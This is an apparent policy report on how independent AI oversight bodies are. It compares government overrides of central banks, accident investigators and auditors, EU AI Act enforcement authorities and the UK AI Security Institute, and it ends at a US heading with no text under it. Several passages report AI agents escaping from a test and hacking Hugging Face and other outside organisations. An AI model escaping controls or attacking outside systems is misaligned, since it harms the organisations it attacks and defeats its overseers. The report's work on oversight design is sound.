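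Courts offer a second check. A company that loses a licence can ask a court to cancel the decision, and the judges compare the regulator's stated reasons with the statute. Tucker would make this review stricter where the regulator's goal is vague or basic rights are at stake. Judges would ask only whether the decision was unreasonable if neither condition applied, and would also ask whether it was proportionate and whether it was right if both did. He does not think judges, however strict, can make up for a lack of democratic consent.

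Parliamentary hearings force a body's leaders to explain themselves, but a committee that dislikes the explanation cannot change the decision. Its influence over appointments depends on whether the law requires its consent. For most British public posts, a committee can question the minister's candidate but not block the appointment. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts, is an exception. The chancellor, Britain's finance minister, needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the office's leaders.

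Audits check whether a body spends its money lawfully and well. Two accounting firms audit the Bank of Canada every year, and the finance minister can widen the audit or request special reports (Ambler, Kronick and Koeppl, *Don't Take It for Granted*, 2025). A hostile minister could use a similar power to harass an AI body after an unwelcome finding. It is safer to have an auditor who works for parliament, such as Britain's auditor general, who by law may not question the merits of a public body's policy objectives.

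### The Coyne affair

Canada gave its government an open power to overrule the central bank after a damaging dispute, which Chant (2022) recounts in *The Ebb and Flow of Bank of Canada Independence*. In the late 1950s the Bank of Canada's governor, James Coyne, raised interest rates to fight inflation. The policy was unpopular, and ministers denied responsibility for it. Coyne then gave eight speeches, many about matters outside his job, and strongly criticised the government's policies.

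The government wanted Coyne gone and used his pension as a pretext. The Bank's directors had voted to raise the pension in February 1960, with a senior finance official at the meeting. In 1961 the House of Commons passed a bill declaring his office vacant. The Senate, where the opposition had a majority, let him defend himself before a committee and rejected the bill. He resigned after the vote.

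In *Revisiting the Coyne Affair*, Siklos (2010) tested the Bank of Canada's decisions against the data it had at the time. He judged the case against Coyne "not proven" but found a brief period when policy was excessively tight. The Bank had probably made a mistake that the government had no orderly way to correct.

Coyne's successor, Louis Rasminsky, published his terms when he took the job. Rasminsky (1961) wrote that the Bank should ordinarily run monetary policy. If a serious conflict persisted after long efforts to resolve it, the government should be able to instruct the Bank formally, and would then be directly responsible for the policy. A governor who could not carry out the instruction in good conscience should resign. Parliament wrote the government's power to instruct the Bank into law in 1967.

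### Two ways to overrule a central bank

The table compares the Government of Canada's *Bank of Canada Act* (1985) with section 19 of the British act, in *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998).

| | Canada: directive (section 14) | UK: reserve power (section 19) |
|---|---|---|
| When the government may use it | The minister and the Bank still disagree about monetary policy after consulting each other | The public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it |
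| Who decides | The finance minister, with cabinet approval, after consulting the governor | The Treasury, after consulting the governor |
| Publicity | A written directive in specific terms, which the government publishes immediately and puts before Parliament within 15 sitting days at most | An order that the government puts before Parliament after making it |
| Vote in Parliament | None | The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it |
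| Duration | Whatever period the directive specifies | Three months at most |

The British power is harder to use, but it has gaps. The 28 days do not include any time when Parliament is dissolved or either House is away for more than four days. An order made at the start of a six-week recess could therefore last ten weeks without a vote. Section 19 does not stop the Treasury from making a new order when the old one expires. An AI version should also require the government to give its reasons, which neither law expressly does.

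When MNI published *BOC Needs Better Legal Protection Of Its Autonomy-CD Howe*, its report on the paper by Ambler and colleagues, no Canadian government had issued a directive to the Bank of Canada. Past governors had signalled that they would resign if they received one.

A public order does less harm than private pressure, mainly because people know who made the decision. A minister who privately telephones a regulator can take credit for a good result and blame the regulator for a bad one. Ministers also take a political risk when they issue public orders, so they are likely to save them for serious disagreements. An official under informal pressure can refuse to act without a public order. Richard Nixon's frequent contacts with the Federal Reserve show how tempting private persuasion is.

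This works only if the official's job is safe. Canada's governor holds office during "good behaviour", so a minister cannot simply dismiss a governor who asks for a written directive. A US president could fire the head of an AI regulator for making the same request. The law must also rule out other kinds of instruction. The British act did this by removing monetary policy from the Treasury's older, general power to direct the Bank.

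Some critics object to the override itself. Tax Research UK's *Why the Bank of England's independence is just a charade* (2015) argues that the Bank has always done what the Treasury wants because the Treasury can suspend its independence at any time. The lack of directives in Canada does not refute this argument, since a central bank that complies in advance would not need to be given one. EU judges would probably reject an override for data protection authorities, since they ruled against a similar power in Germany.

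Ambler and colleagues share some of this concern. They would require the finance minister to bring a motion to Parliament before issuing a directive, so that the opposition and the financial markets could react first. For AI, Parliament's scrutiny would matter more than the markets' reaction, since investors might welcome the directive.

### Bodies that only find facts

Government AI institutes are more like accident investigators, statistics offices and national auditors than like central banks. Investigators, statisticians and auditors mostly make no decisions that a minister would need to overrule, but they must be able to publish what they find.

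Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation requires each country to have an accident investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere. Investigators produce a preliminary report within 30 days and a public final report within 12 months, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by IFALPA, the international pilots' federation. If the final report is late, they must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. Because these deadlines are widely known, a government would have to miss one publicly to suppress a report.

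Some governments have done so anyway. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency responsible for Annex 13, is revising its rules because some investigations ended early or were handed to other organisations, so the safety report came late or never appeared (ATC News' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest*). The concern arose from recent accidents that may have involved deliberate interference with aircraft, where a government may have more to hide.

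The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends safety improvements, but cannot order anyone to make them. Its statute lets the president remove a member only for cause. President Trump fired its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 without giving a reason, according to a letter from senators (Office of Senator Warner, 2025). In March 2026 he fired Todd Inman, who had been the lead board member at the scene of a collision near Washington that killed 67 people. *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'* (Funk, 2026) reports that the White House cited drinking on the job, harassment of staff and missed meetings, all of which Inman denied.

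Another member, Michael Graham, then announced that he would retire on 2 October, a few months after the Senate had confirmed him for a new term. His retirement would leave the board with three members, the minimum it needs to act, unless someone new arrived first (Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*). A president could then stop the board from acting by firing one more member and leaving the seat empty.

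On 31 October a federal judge dismissed Brown's legal challenge. She held that after *Slaughter* the law cannot protect the board's members from removal, because they use executive power (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Deleeuw*). This suggests that the members of a US AI testing body could also lack protection from removal, even if the body only investigates and recommends. A body that reports to Congress might still be safer.

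The dismissals do not prove that the board has softened any findings. In November its chair publicly pressed for safety fixes before the Army resumed training flights near the collision site (Carter (2026), in *NTSB chief presses for safety fixes before Army resumes flights near DCA*).

The UK Statistics Authority reports to Parliament and can publicly criticise ministers who misuse figures. Ministers used to see important statistics up to 24 hours early, which gave them time to prepare a favourable explanation. The National Statistician ended this early access for the Office for National Statistics in 2017. But an office that is free to publish can still produce unreliable figures. In 2023 the office suspended its usual unemployment estimates because too few people were answering its labour force survey.

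National auditors often have the best protection. Britain's auditor general serves a single ten-year term, has a legal right to see government documents and reports to the House of Commons. Only a vote of both Houses can remove the auditor general, and a parliamentary commission, rather than the Treasury, examines the office's budget. Such rules do not always hold. In 2020 Ghana's president ordered the auditor general, Daniel Domelevo, to take his accumulated leave. The Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that this was unconstitutional, but by then he had retired.

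An AI institute could copy the most useful of these rules. The law could require a publication date to be set when testing begins, and let ministers see a report early only to check for security risks. If the institute missed the date, it would have to explain the delay publicly.

### When a minister wants to release an unsafe model

Suppose a body tests models and can block any it finds unsafe. A new model from the country's leading developer breaks into a well-defended test network in 14 of 20 attempts, and the testers judge it unsafe. The minister wants it released so hospitals can use it to find flaws in their systems.

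If a minister can give an oversight body private instructions, one telephone call may be enough to change a report. A head who hopes for a second term may replace the report's figure for the risk with the word "manageable". The developer then releases the model, and hospitals that trust the report do little to prepare. If criminals use the model against those hospitals, the body takes the blame for the minister's decision. The head may also change the next report without being asked.

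With an open override, the body publishes the 14 successful attacks and blocks the model. To lift the block, the minister has to sign an order that names the model, gives reasons and expires after three months. Hospitals know what to expect and can strengthen their networks. If an attack follows, voters know whom to blame. If hospitals instead fix thousands of flaws and no attack comes, the body has a reason to reconsider its threshold.

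An order about AI may be harder to reverse than one about interest rates. If the developer lets people download the model, they can keep their copies even if Parliament votes against the order 28 days later. Parliament should therefore vote before the order takes effect, much as Ambler and colleagues propose for Canada. In an emergency, the minister could let a few hospitals use the model on the developer's computers, where the developer could switch it off.

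If the body is fully independent, the model stays off the market. The minister can argue in public or ask parliament to change the law. The developer can sue, but judges would mainly check whether the body had followed the statute. This is the best outcome if the minister only wanted to help the company, but the worst if the testers were too cautious, because criminals may find the hospitals' flaws first with a model from another country. Full independence also gives the minister a strong reason to fill the next vacancy with someone more agreeable.

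An open override is the best of these arrangements for decisions about release, as long as the head of the body cannot be dismissed for insisting on a written order. The minister may decide that the benefits to hospitals justify the risk, but should not be able to change the number of successful attacks or delay its publication. An institute that only runs tests, and makes no decisions about release, does not need an override.

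## How independent are the authorities that enforce the EU AI Act?

Most of the authorities that enforce the EU AI Act have much weaker legal safeguards for their independence than data protection authorities have. National authorities must act independently, but the Act does not limit a government's power to replace their leaders. The AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, is part of the European Commission and has no legal independence from it. Only the authorities that oversee certain uses of AI in policing, migration, justice and elections have to meet the same independence standard as data protection authorities.

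### Who enforces which rules

National governments and the Commission share enforcement of the Act (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). Each member state must name a market surveillance authority, which investigates AI systems already on the market and can impose fines. It must also name a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that assess certain high-risk systems before sale. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications or helps police to assess evidence.

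Only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, also put the office in charge of many AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, these include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still oversee some of these systems, such as AI in critical infrastructure.

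The Omnibus also postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission had wanted the start date to depend partly on its own decision that supporting standards were ready. The legislators instead chose fixed dates, which leave companies less to lobby the Commission about.

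### What Article 70 requires

The current text of Article 70, the Act's general rule on independence, requires national authorities to "exercise their powers independently, impartially and without bias" (European Commission, *Article 70*). The stated purpose is to keep their work objective and ensure that the Act takes effect. The table compares this rule with the GDPR's requirements for data protection authorities.

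| Subject | AI Act, Article 70 | GDPR, Articles 52 to 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Independently, impartially and without bias" | "Complete independence" |
| What it applies to | The exercise of powers | The performance of tasks and exercise of powers |
| Instructions | No express ban | Members may not seek or take them from anybody |
| Members' conduct | No action incompatible with their duties | The same, and no incompatible job |
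| Money | "Adequate" resources, with a report to the Commission every two years | Necessary resources and a separate public budget |
| Staff | Enough permanently available experts in AI, data, security and fundamental rights | The authority chooses its staff and has sole direction of them |
| Appointment and dismissal | No rule | A transparent procedure, a term of at least four years and two grounds for dismissal |

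The words "impartially" and "without bias" in Article 70 cover an official who favours a company when no minister has applied pressure. But the article does not protect officials from losing their jobs for resisting a minister. Its provisions on expertise are stronger, since they list the subjects that an authority's staff must understand.

Governments can appoint any kind of public entity to enforce the Act, including a competition or cybersecurity agency, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Act* notes.

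### Police, borders and courts

Article 74(8) sets a stricter rule for AI in areas where the state is often the user. It covers high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, border control, the administration of justice and democratic processes, along with biometric systems used for these purposes. The European Commission's *Article 74* requires states to assign supervision of these systems to a data protection authority or to another body that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the EU's 2016 directive on police data.

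Those conditions closely match the GDPR's, including its limits on dismissal. A police minister therefore can't lawfully dismiss an official for an unwelcome ruling on facial recognition.

The Omnibus may have opened a gap in this protection. A company might build a system for analysing evidence on its own general-purpose model and sell it to the police. The Commission's AI Office now supervises the company's duties for systems built this way, with an exception for policing that refers to systems "provided by" law enforcement authorities. On that wording, the police force would still answer to an independent national authority, but the company would answer to the Commission. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, describes the exception more broadly, as covering systems that the police use, which would put the company back under the national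 authority.

### What governments have chosen

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed national contact points for only eight of the 27: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. Three of those were provisional, and the other 19 entries were blank. Denmark's entry was blank even though it had passed its national law in 2025, so a blank entry does not always mean that a country had done nothing. The Commission can take a state to court for missing the deadline.

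Germany's implementing legislation gives most of the enforcement work to the Bundesnetzagentur, the network regulator, and creates an independent chamber inside it for the sensitive uses in Article 74(8). This resembles one of the options in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024), which recommended an AI competence centre within an existing German regulator because a new agency would take too long to build. Germany's data protection authorities had wanted to oversee the sensitive uses themselves.

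Banning instructions to the chamber would not be enough to satisfy Article 74(8). If the people who prepare its cases depended for promotion on managers who take orders from a ministry, the chamber would have a weakness similar to that of Austria's data protection authority.

In a law of September 2025, Italy chose two government agencies as its authorities under the Act. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) supervises the market, and the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) is the notifying authority. The prime minister appoints ACN's director-general and can dismiss them at will. Italy's data protection authority objected that the job needed an independent body. In its 2024 comments on the bill, the Commission reminded Italy that supervisors of the sensitive uses must be as independent as data protection authorities. ACN would struggle to meet that standard while the prime minister has this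 power over its head. Italy can argue that Article 70 allows the arrangement for AI systems with other uses.

Spain created a specialist body, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), before the Act became law. A specialist agency should find it easier to build expertise, but AESIA's president is also the state secretary responsible for AI policy, and therefore promotes the technology as well as supervising it.

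Luxembourg provisionally chose its data protection authority to enforce the AI Act. This indirectly gives AI supervision a good deal of protection, because the GDPR shields the authority's leaders from removal by a government that wants to punish them for an AI decision. The government could still underfund the extra work.

The Commission's list of contact points names the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment for Ireland. Article 70 requires the contact point to be a market surveillance authority, so at least on paper, one of the authorities that the Act requires to be independent is a minister whose job includes attracting companies to Ireland.

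### Would the Court of Justice read Article 70 strictly?

There is a good case for reading Article 70 strictly. In its 2010 ruling against Germany, the court started from the ordinary meaning of "independence", which for a public body is freedom from instructions and pressure. Article 70 uses the same idea. Like Article 70, the data protection directive required authorities to be independent in carrying out their functions, and the court still drew conclusions from this about staff and early dismissal. The two laws also have similar reasons for requiring independence, including the risk of prior compliance.

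The wording of Article 70, however, suggests that it requires less independence than data protection law does. In the data protection cases, the court relied on the word "complete", which Article 70 lacks. The EU legislature had already written a ban on instructions and rules on dismissal into the GDPR, but it included those protections in the AI Act only by reference, in Article 74(8), and only for some uses. If Article 70 already required them for every authority, Article 74(8) would add very little.

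The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance uses nearly the same words as Article 70 for the authorities that check products such as toys and machinery, and in many countries these are ordinary government agencies. A strict reading of those words could suggest that all these agencies had been unlawful for years. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 154* shows that the AI Act's preamble repeats Article 70 almost word for word, so it does not do much to clarify the meaning. The Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees independent supervision of data protection but not of AI.

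The court would probably settle on something between the two. If a minister told an authority to drop a case against a large employer, that would breach Article 70 on almost any reading, because the authority would not be exercising its powers independently. The result would be much less certain if the head of the authority were a ministry official whom the minister could transfer at any time. The court would find a breach if it applied its reasoning about prior compliance, but it would have to infer a rule on job security that the legislature left out. If it declined to infer that rule, Article 70 would protect little more than functional independence.

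Such a case could reach the court in two ways. The Commission could sue a member state, as it did over data protection. Its case against Germany took about five years, and its case against Austria about seven. A company challenging a fine could also argue in a national court that the authority lacked independence, and that court could ask the Court of Justice what Article 70 means.

### Who controls the AI Office?

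Article 70 covers only national authorities, so it does not apply to the AI Office. The Act defines the office as a "function" of the Commission and treats references to the office as references to the Commission, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64* explains. The new *Article 75c* gives the "AI Office" power to fine companies over AI systems, but under that definition the power belongs to the Commission. The Commission's 27 members are politicians whom national governments nominate and the European Parliament approves. They normally decide together, but they can authorise one commissioner to act for them.

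The AI Office was formerly a directorate of the Commission's technology department, DG CNECT, according to Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024). The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* keeps it within that department and under the department's annual management plan. The table applies the eight channels of control.

| Channel | What the Commission controls | What protects the office |
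|---|---|---|
| Appointment | It chooses the head, as it does for its other directors | EU civil service rules on recruitment |
| Removal | It can move the head to another post | A permanent official can challenge a transfer in court |
| Instructions | Superiors can direct the work, and commissioners decide on fines | National governments may not instruct commissioners |
| Budget | The office relies on its department's staff and an EU technology programme | Fines over AI systems go to the general EU budget, so the office gains nothing by imposing them |
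| Staff | The department decides how many people it can spare | EU rules on conflicts of interest and later jobs |
| Access to information | Superiors can see unfinished work | The office can demand documents and access to models from companies |
| Publication | It can decide when to release test results | Little, since the Act sets no publication date |
| Abolition or restructuring | It can rewrite the founding decision | The Commission would still have to enforce the Act |

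The office also has to promote AI. Under its founding decision, it must speed up the use of trustworthy AI and contribute to the EU's competitiveness and economic growth. The European Commission lists separate units for AI innovation and robotics as well as units for safety and compliance. A decision to withdraw a popular European model would therefore further the office's enforcement work at the expense of its promotion of AI.

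Staffing has been a practical weakness at the European Commission's AI Office. The post of head of AI safety was vacant for about 18 months, until December 2025 (Bertuzzi 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The office later had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). It also appointed the computer scientist Alessandro Abate as lead scientific adviser (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*).

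Companies can also try to influence the Commission's AI policy at a level above the office. In June 2026 the Commission drew criticism over conflicts of interest when it chose Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, as an adviser on industrial AI. Siemens had helped to secure a rollback of the EU's AI rules only weeks earlier, according to *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026). Snabe has no enforcement role, but in November he presented his plans to the AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act.

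### Safeguards around the office

The main outside check on the AI Office is a scientific panel of experts. The Commission selects its members, but the Act requires them to be independent of AI developers and forbids them to take instructions. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" that a model may pose a serious risk, which makes it harder for the office to claim it did not know. However, the Commission may decide not to act on an alert. The panel would be much harder to ignore if the Commission had to publish each alert with its reply, leaving out details that could help criminals.

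The Omnibus added a useful protection against inaction. If a national authority has good reason to suspect that an AI system under the office's control breaks the rules, it can ask the office to investigate. The office must say within four months whether it will use its powers, and give reasons if it won't. The Act sets no equivalent deadline for complaints about an AI model itself.

For the systems it took over, the office also gained stronger tools, including on-site inspections, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase its fines. Under *Article 75b*, the office can close a case by making a company's promises binding. This can fix a problem quickly, but it also lets the Commission end a politically awkward case without deciding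 whether the company broke the law. The office can reopen the case if the company has broken its promises or supplied misleading information.

When the office orders tests of certain high-risk systems before sale, the Commission assigns the work to an approved testing body, and the company pays that body directly. Normally, the company would also choose the tester. The tester has less reason to please the company because the Commission can take the work away immediately if the tests are poor.

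### Why keep enforcement inside the Commission?

Novelli and colleagues compare three designs for the EU level: a Commission department, a separate agency, and a mixture of the two. The Commission would have the most control over a department and the least over an agency. They prefer the mixture, in which a department works with one or more agencies at arm's length. They note that most EU agencies keep strong ties to a "parent" department, so a separate agency might be less independent than its legal form suggests.

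Defenders of the present arrangement have several good arguments. The Commission has long experience of fining large technology companies under competition law. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, so a country that hosts a leading developer cannot order them to be lenient. If 27 national authorities supervised the same few models, developers could look for the most sympathetic authority. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, which gives voters indirect control that they would not have over a separate agency.

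An agency would also face a legal obstacle, because the Court of Justice has long limited how much open-ended discretion EU institutions may delegate to other bodies, and deciding whether a model's risks justify a recall involves a lot of judgement. A separate agency could still test models and publish the results, which would shield the findings from political pressure, while the commissioners kept the political decisions on fines and recalls.

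The present design is a problem because the Commission has other interests in the companies it supervises. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was seeking American support for a global AI agreement while questioning two of the largest American developers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, was involved in both. A fine could make the diplomacy harder, and a commissioner could reasonably care about that. But if the Commission dropped a case, the public could not tell whether it did so because of the evidence or the diplomacy.

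### The first investigations

The office's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The office can demand information, test models, and order a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

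The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may reduce its dependence on what developers choose to disclose. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the attack from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

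In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had asked for more information because it considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. By late November the Commission had asked both companies for further details, including how many incidents had occurred and how their safety practices had changed.

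In September, the Commission's spokesman said it could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, the Commission had not announced a fine or recall under these powers, and no court had examined the independence of the office or of a national AI authority.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI agent escaped from a test. The Commission could therefore close the case for a sound legal reason, or use the exemption as an excuse. Readers could more easily tell which if the office's lawyers and technical staff recorded their recommendation before the commissioners decided, and the Commission published it with the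 decision.

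## How independent are the government AI institutes?

No law protects the independence of either the British or the American AI institute. Both governments set theirs up in November 2023 without legislation, so they have been free to rename the institutes and redirect their work by announcement. In practice the British institute is much stronger. It has about eight times as much money and still publishes findings, while the American one lost two directors in 2026 and stopped publishing. But the British institute owes these advantages to the support of successive prime ministers, and a future one could withdraw that support.

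### Britain: an institute that ministers can move

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping criminals to hack computer networks or make biological weapons. Rishi Sunak's government created it as a team within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where it remains. No statute sets out its tasks, its budget or the terms on which its leaders serve.

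In November 2024 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new government, said he would legislate to make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn Britain's AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body. According to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI.

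In February 2025 Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and changed its remit. He told it to concentrate on crime and national security, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The same announcement included an agreement with the developer Anthropic to explore using its AI in public services. An elected minister may reasonably choose what a publicly funded laboratory studies, and there is no sign that Kyle tried to change a result. But a minister who can take a subject away from the institute can prevent it from producing awkward findings on that subject.

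In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the technology department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. He needed no vote to move the institute, and announced the change in a short Cabinet Office fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the job of spreading AI through the public sector. A new AI Taskforce, close to the prime minister, would look for ways to use AI for growth.

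Seven weeks after the reorganisation, ministers admitted that parts of the old department still had not been reassigned (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). At the end of November, the institute's website still described it as part of the abolished department.

The move gave the institute more direct access to the prime minister, and Burnham does not seem to have meant it as an attack. The technology department had also promoted AI, so the conflict of interest is not new, but the Cabinet Office now has a more direct stake in the institute's results. If the institute finds a serious flaw in a model that the civil service has just adopted, it will embarrass the department that pays its staff.

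That department also controls the institute's budget. ABC News puts the American institute's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies that AISI gets roughly $80 million. Ministers could cut this without a separate vote in Parliament because it is part of a much larger departmental budget.

### People close to Downing Street

Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She stepped back from these full-time jobs for personal reasons, and the government made her the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In that announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building the institute and for establishing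 AI Growth Zones, where the government encourages companies to build data centres. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, previously advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street.

People with this background know the technology and can get a prime minister's attention. The drawback is that the same person may help both to judge AI companies' models and to attract those companies to Britain. Nothing suggests that Leung softened a finding, but outsiders cannot check how she kept the two jobs apart.

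These appointments look different from the party patronage that Ennser-Jedenastik found at well-protected European regulators. De Zoete advised a Conservative prime minister and now runs the institute under Labour. Ministers who can redirect an institute whenever they like have less need to fill it with allies. If Parliament gave the institute's director a long, secure term, ministers could have more reason to appoint an ally.

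No statute gives the directors a fixed term or lists the grounds for removing them. More junior civil servants have some general protection, because since 2010 the law has required departments to choose most of them on merit through open competition, and ministers do not manage them individually. This makes it harder to fill the institute with friendly testers, but the government can still move a director to another post.

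Industry's influence on staff is harder to limit, because few people know the subject. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists the witnesses at a hearing on 13 October 2026. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, appeared as co-founder of an organisation called Resolution. Lord Booth-Smith, formerly Sunak's chief of staff, spoke for Anthropic, which the chair of the research agency ARIA had just agreed to join. AISI's testers can therefore see that people who worked on AI near the top of government go on to join AI companies or start their own organisations.

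De Zoete also gave evidence that afternoon, beside the Cabinet Office's most senior official. The committee had found it hard to meet the institute. In September the committee's chair complained to de Zoete that a July request had still not been confirmed after almost two months (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). The reorganisation happened during that period, so either confusion or reluctance could explain the delay. In either case, the institute had no statutory duty to report to Parliament, and by convention civil servants speak to committees on behalf of their ministers. An auditor or statistician who reports directly to Parliament can contradict a minister much more easily.

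### Testing by permission

AISI has no legal right to see an unreleased model. By October 2025 it had tested over 30 models, some before release and some after. *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer by Narayan (2025), called this work "voluntary collaboration" with developers. This is a good record for a body without powers. Developers have reasons to cooperate, since the institute finds flaws in their models at no charge and knows things about weapons and hacking that companies don't. A company that hopes for government contracts or mild legislation also gains by helping.

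But the number of tests does not show how many models developers withheld, or how long the testers had with each model they tested. *Guardrails for growth* praises the institute's work but explains that developers need not let it see a new model before release or tell it about an accident. If the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, nobody has to act. In a September letter, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had already asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face.

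The report on guardrails identifies ten gaps in British law and makes recommendations on each. The three that matter most for the institute are that it has no statutory power to access models, developers have no duty to report incidents, and no authority can halt a release. The report appeared on 18 November 2026. Governments normally have two months to reply to a committee, so a formal answer is due in January 2027.

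A legal right of access would have limited reach. The committee notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, and a company that wanted British customers would probably comply. But a developer could launch in other countries first, or use a powerful model only internally, and the condition would not apply until it sold the model in Britain.

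Once a developer has published a model that anyone can download, an institute can test it without asking permission. A warning at that point can still help people defend themselves, but nobody can take the model back.

Parliament would also have to decide whether the institute should be able to stop a release. Ministers have so far described its job as research. When a member of the House of Lords asked about giving it binding regulatory functions, Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered for the government that it was committed to scientific research into the most serious emerging risks. Narayan (2026), in a second answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, said in April that the institute's role was to build evidence and inform the government's decisions.

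There is a good argument for keeping research separate from regulation. Engineers may tell a researcher about an odd test result that they would hide from someone who could ban their product, so an institute with the power to ban models might learn less. It would also need as much protection from ministers as a regulator does. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

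Separation would not preserve all of this trust, however. If a regulator acted on the institute's findings, developers would soon treat talking to the institute as talking to the regulator, and they might stop volunteering their models. A separate regulator therefore works best if the institute gets a legal right of access to the models at the same time.

The institute currently has no obvious recipient for its findings apart from ministers and the developers. Many British regulators deal with some of the harms from AI, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinates them.

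### A letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The next day he read parts of it to a committee of senior MPs, as transcribed in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They did not know how far this would go, or whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

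This is a blunt message from officials to a government that wants AI to produce economic growth. The prime minister's office published the letter that afternoon, and the institute put it on its website. Burnham said humans had to remain in control of AI and proposed four principles for Britain's coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Under one, independent experts would check how developers manage risk, perhaps from inside the laboratories.

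The episode is good evidence that the institute has influence, but weaker evidence that it is independent. Burnham had been preparing a new position on AI for some time, partly in conversations with developers, and the letter helped him justify it. He also chose when to reveal the letter and which passages to read out. The institute's independence would be tested by a letter that contradicted the prime minister, for example by warning that a model the government had just bought was unsafe. The directors could write such a letter, but no rule would require anyone to publish it.

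The four principles do not by themselves give anyone the right to enter a laboratory. At the same hearing, Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about it. The public will learn little from checks made inside a company if the company can still redact the evidence.

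### The United States: three names in three years

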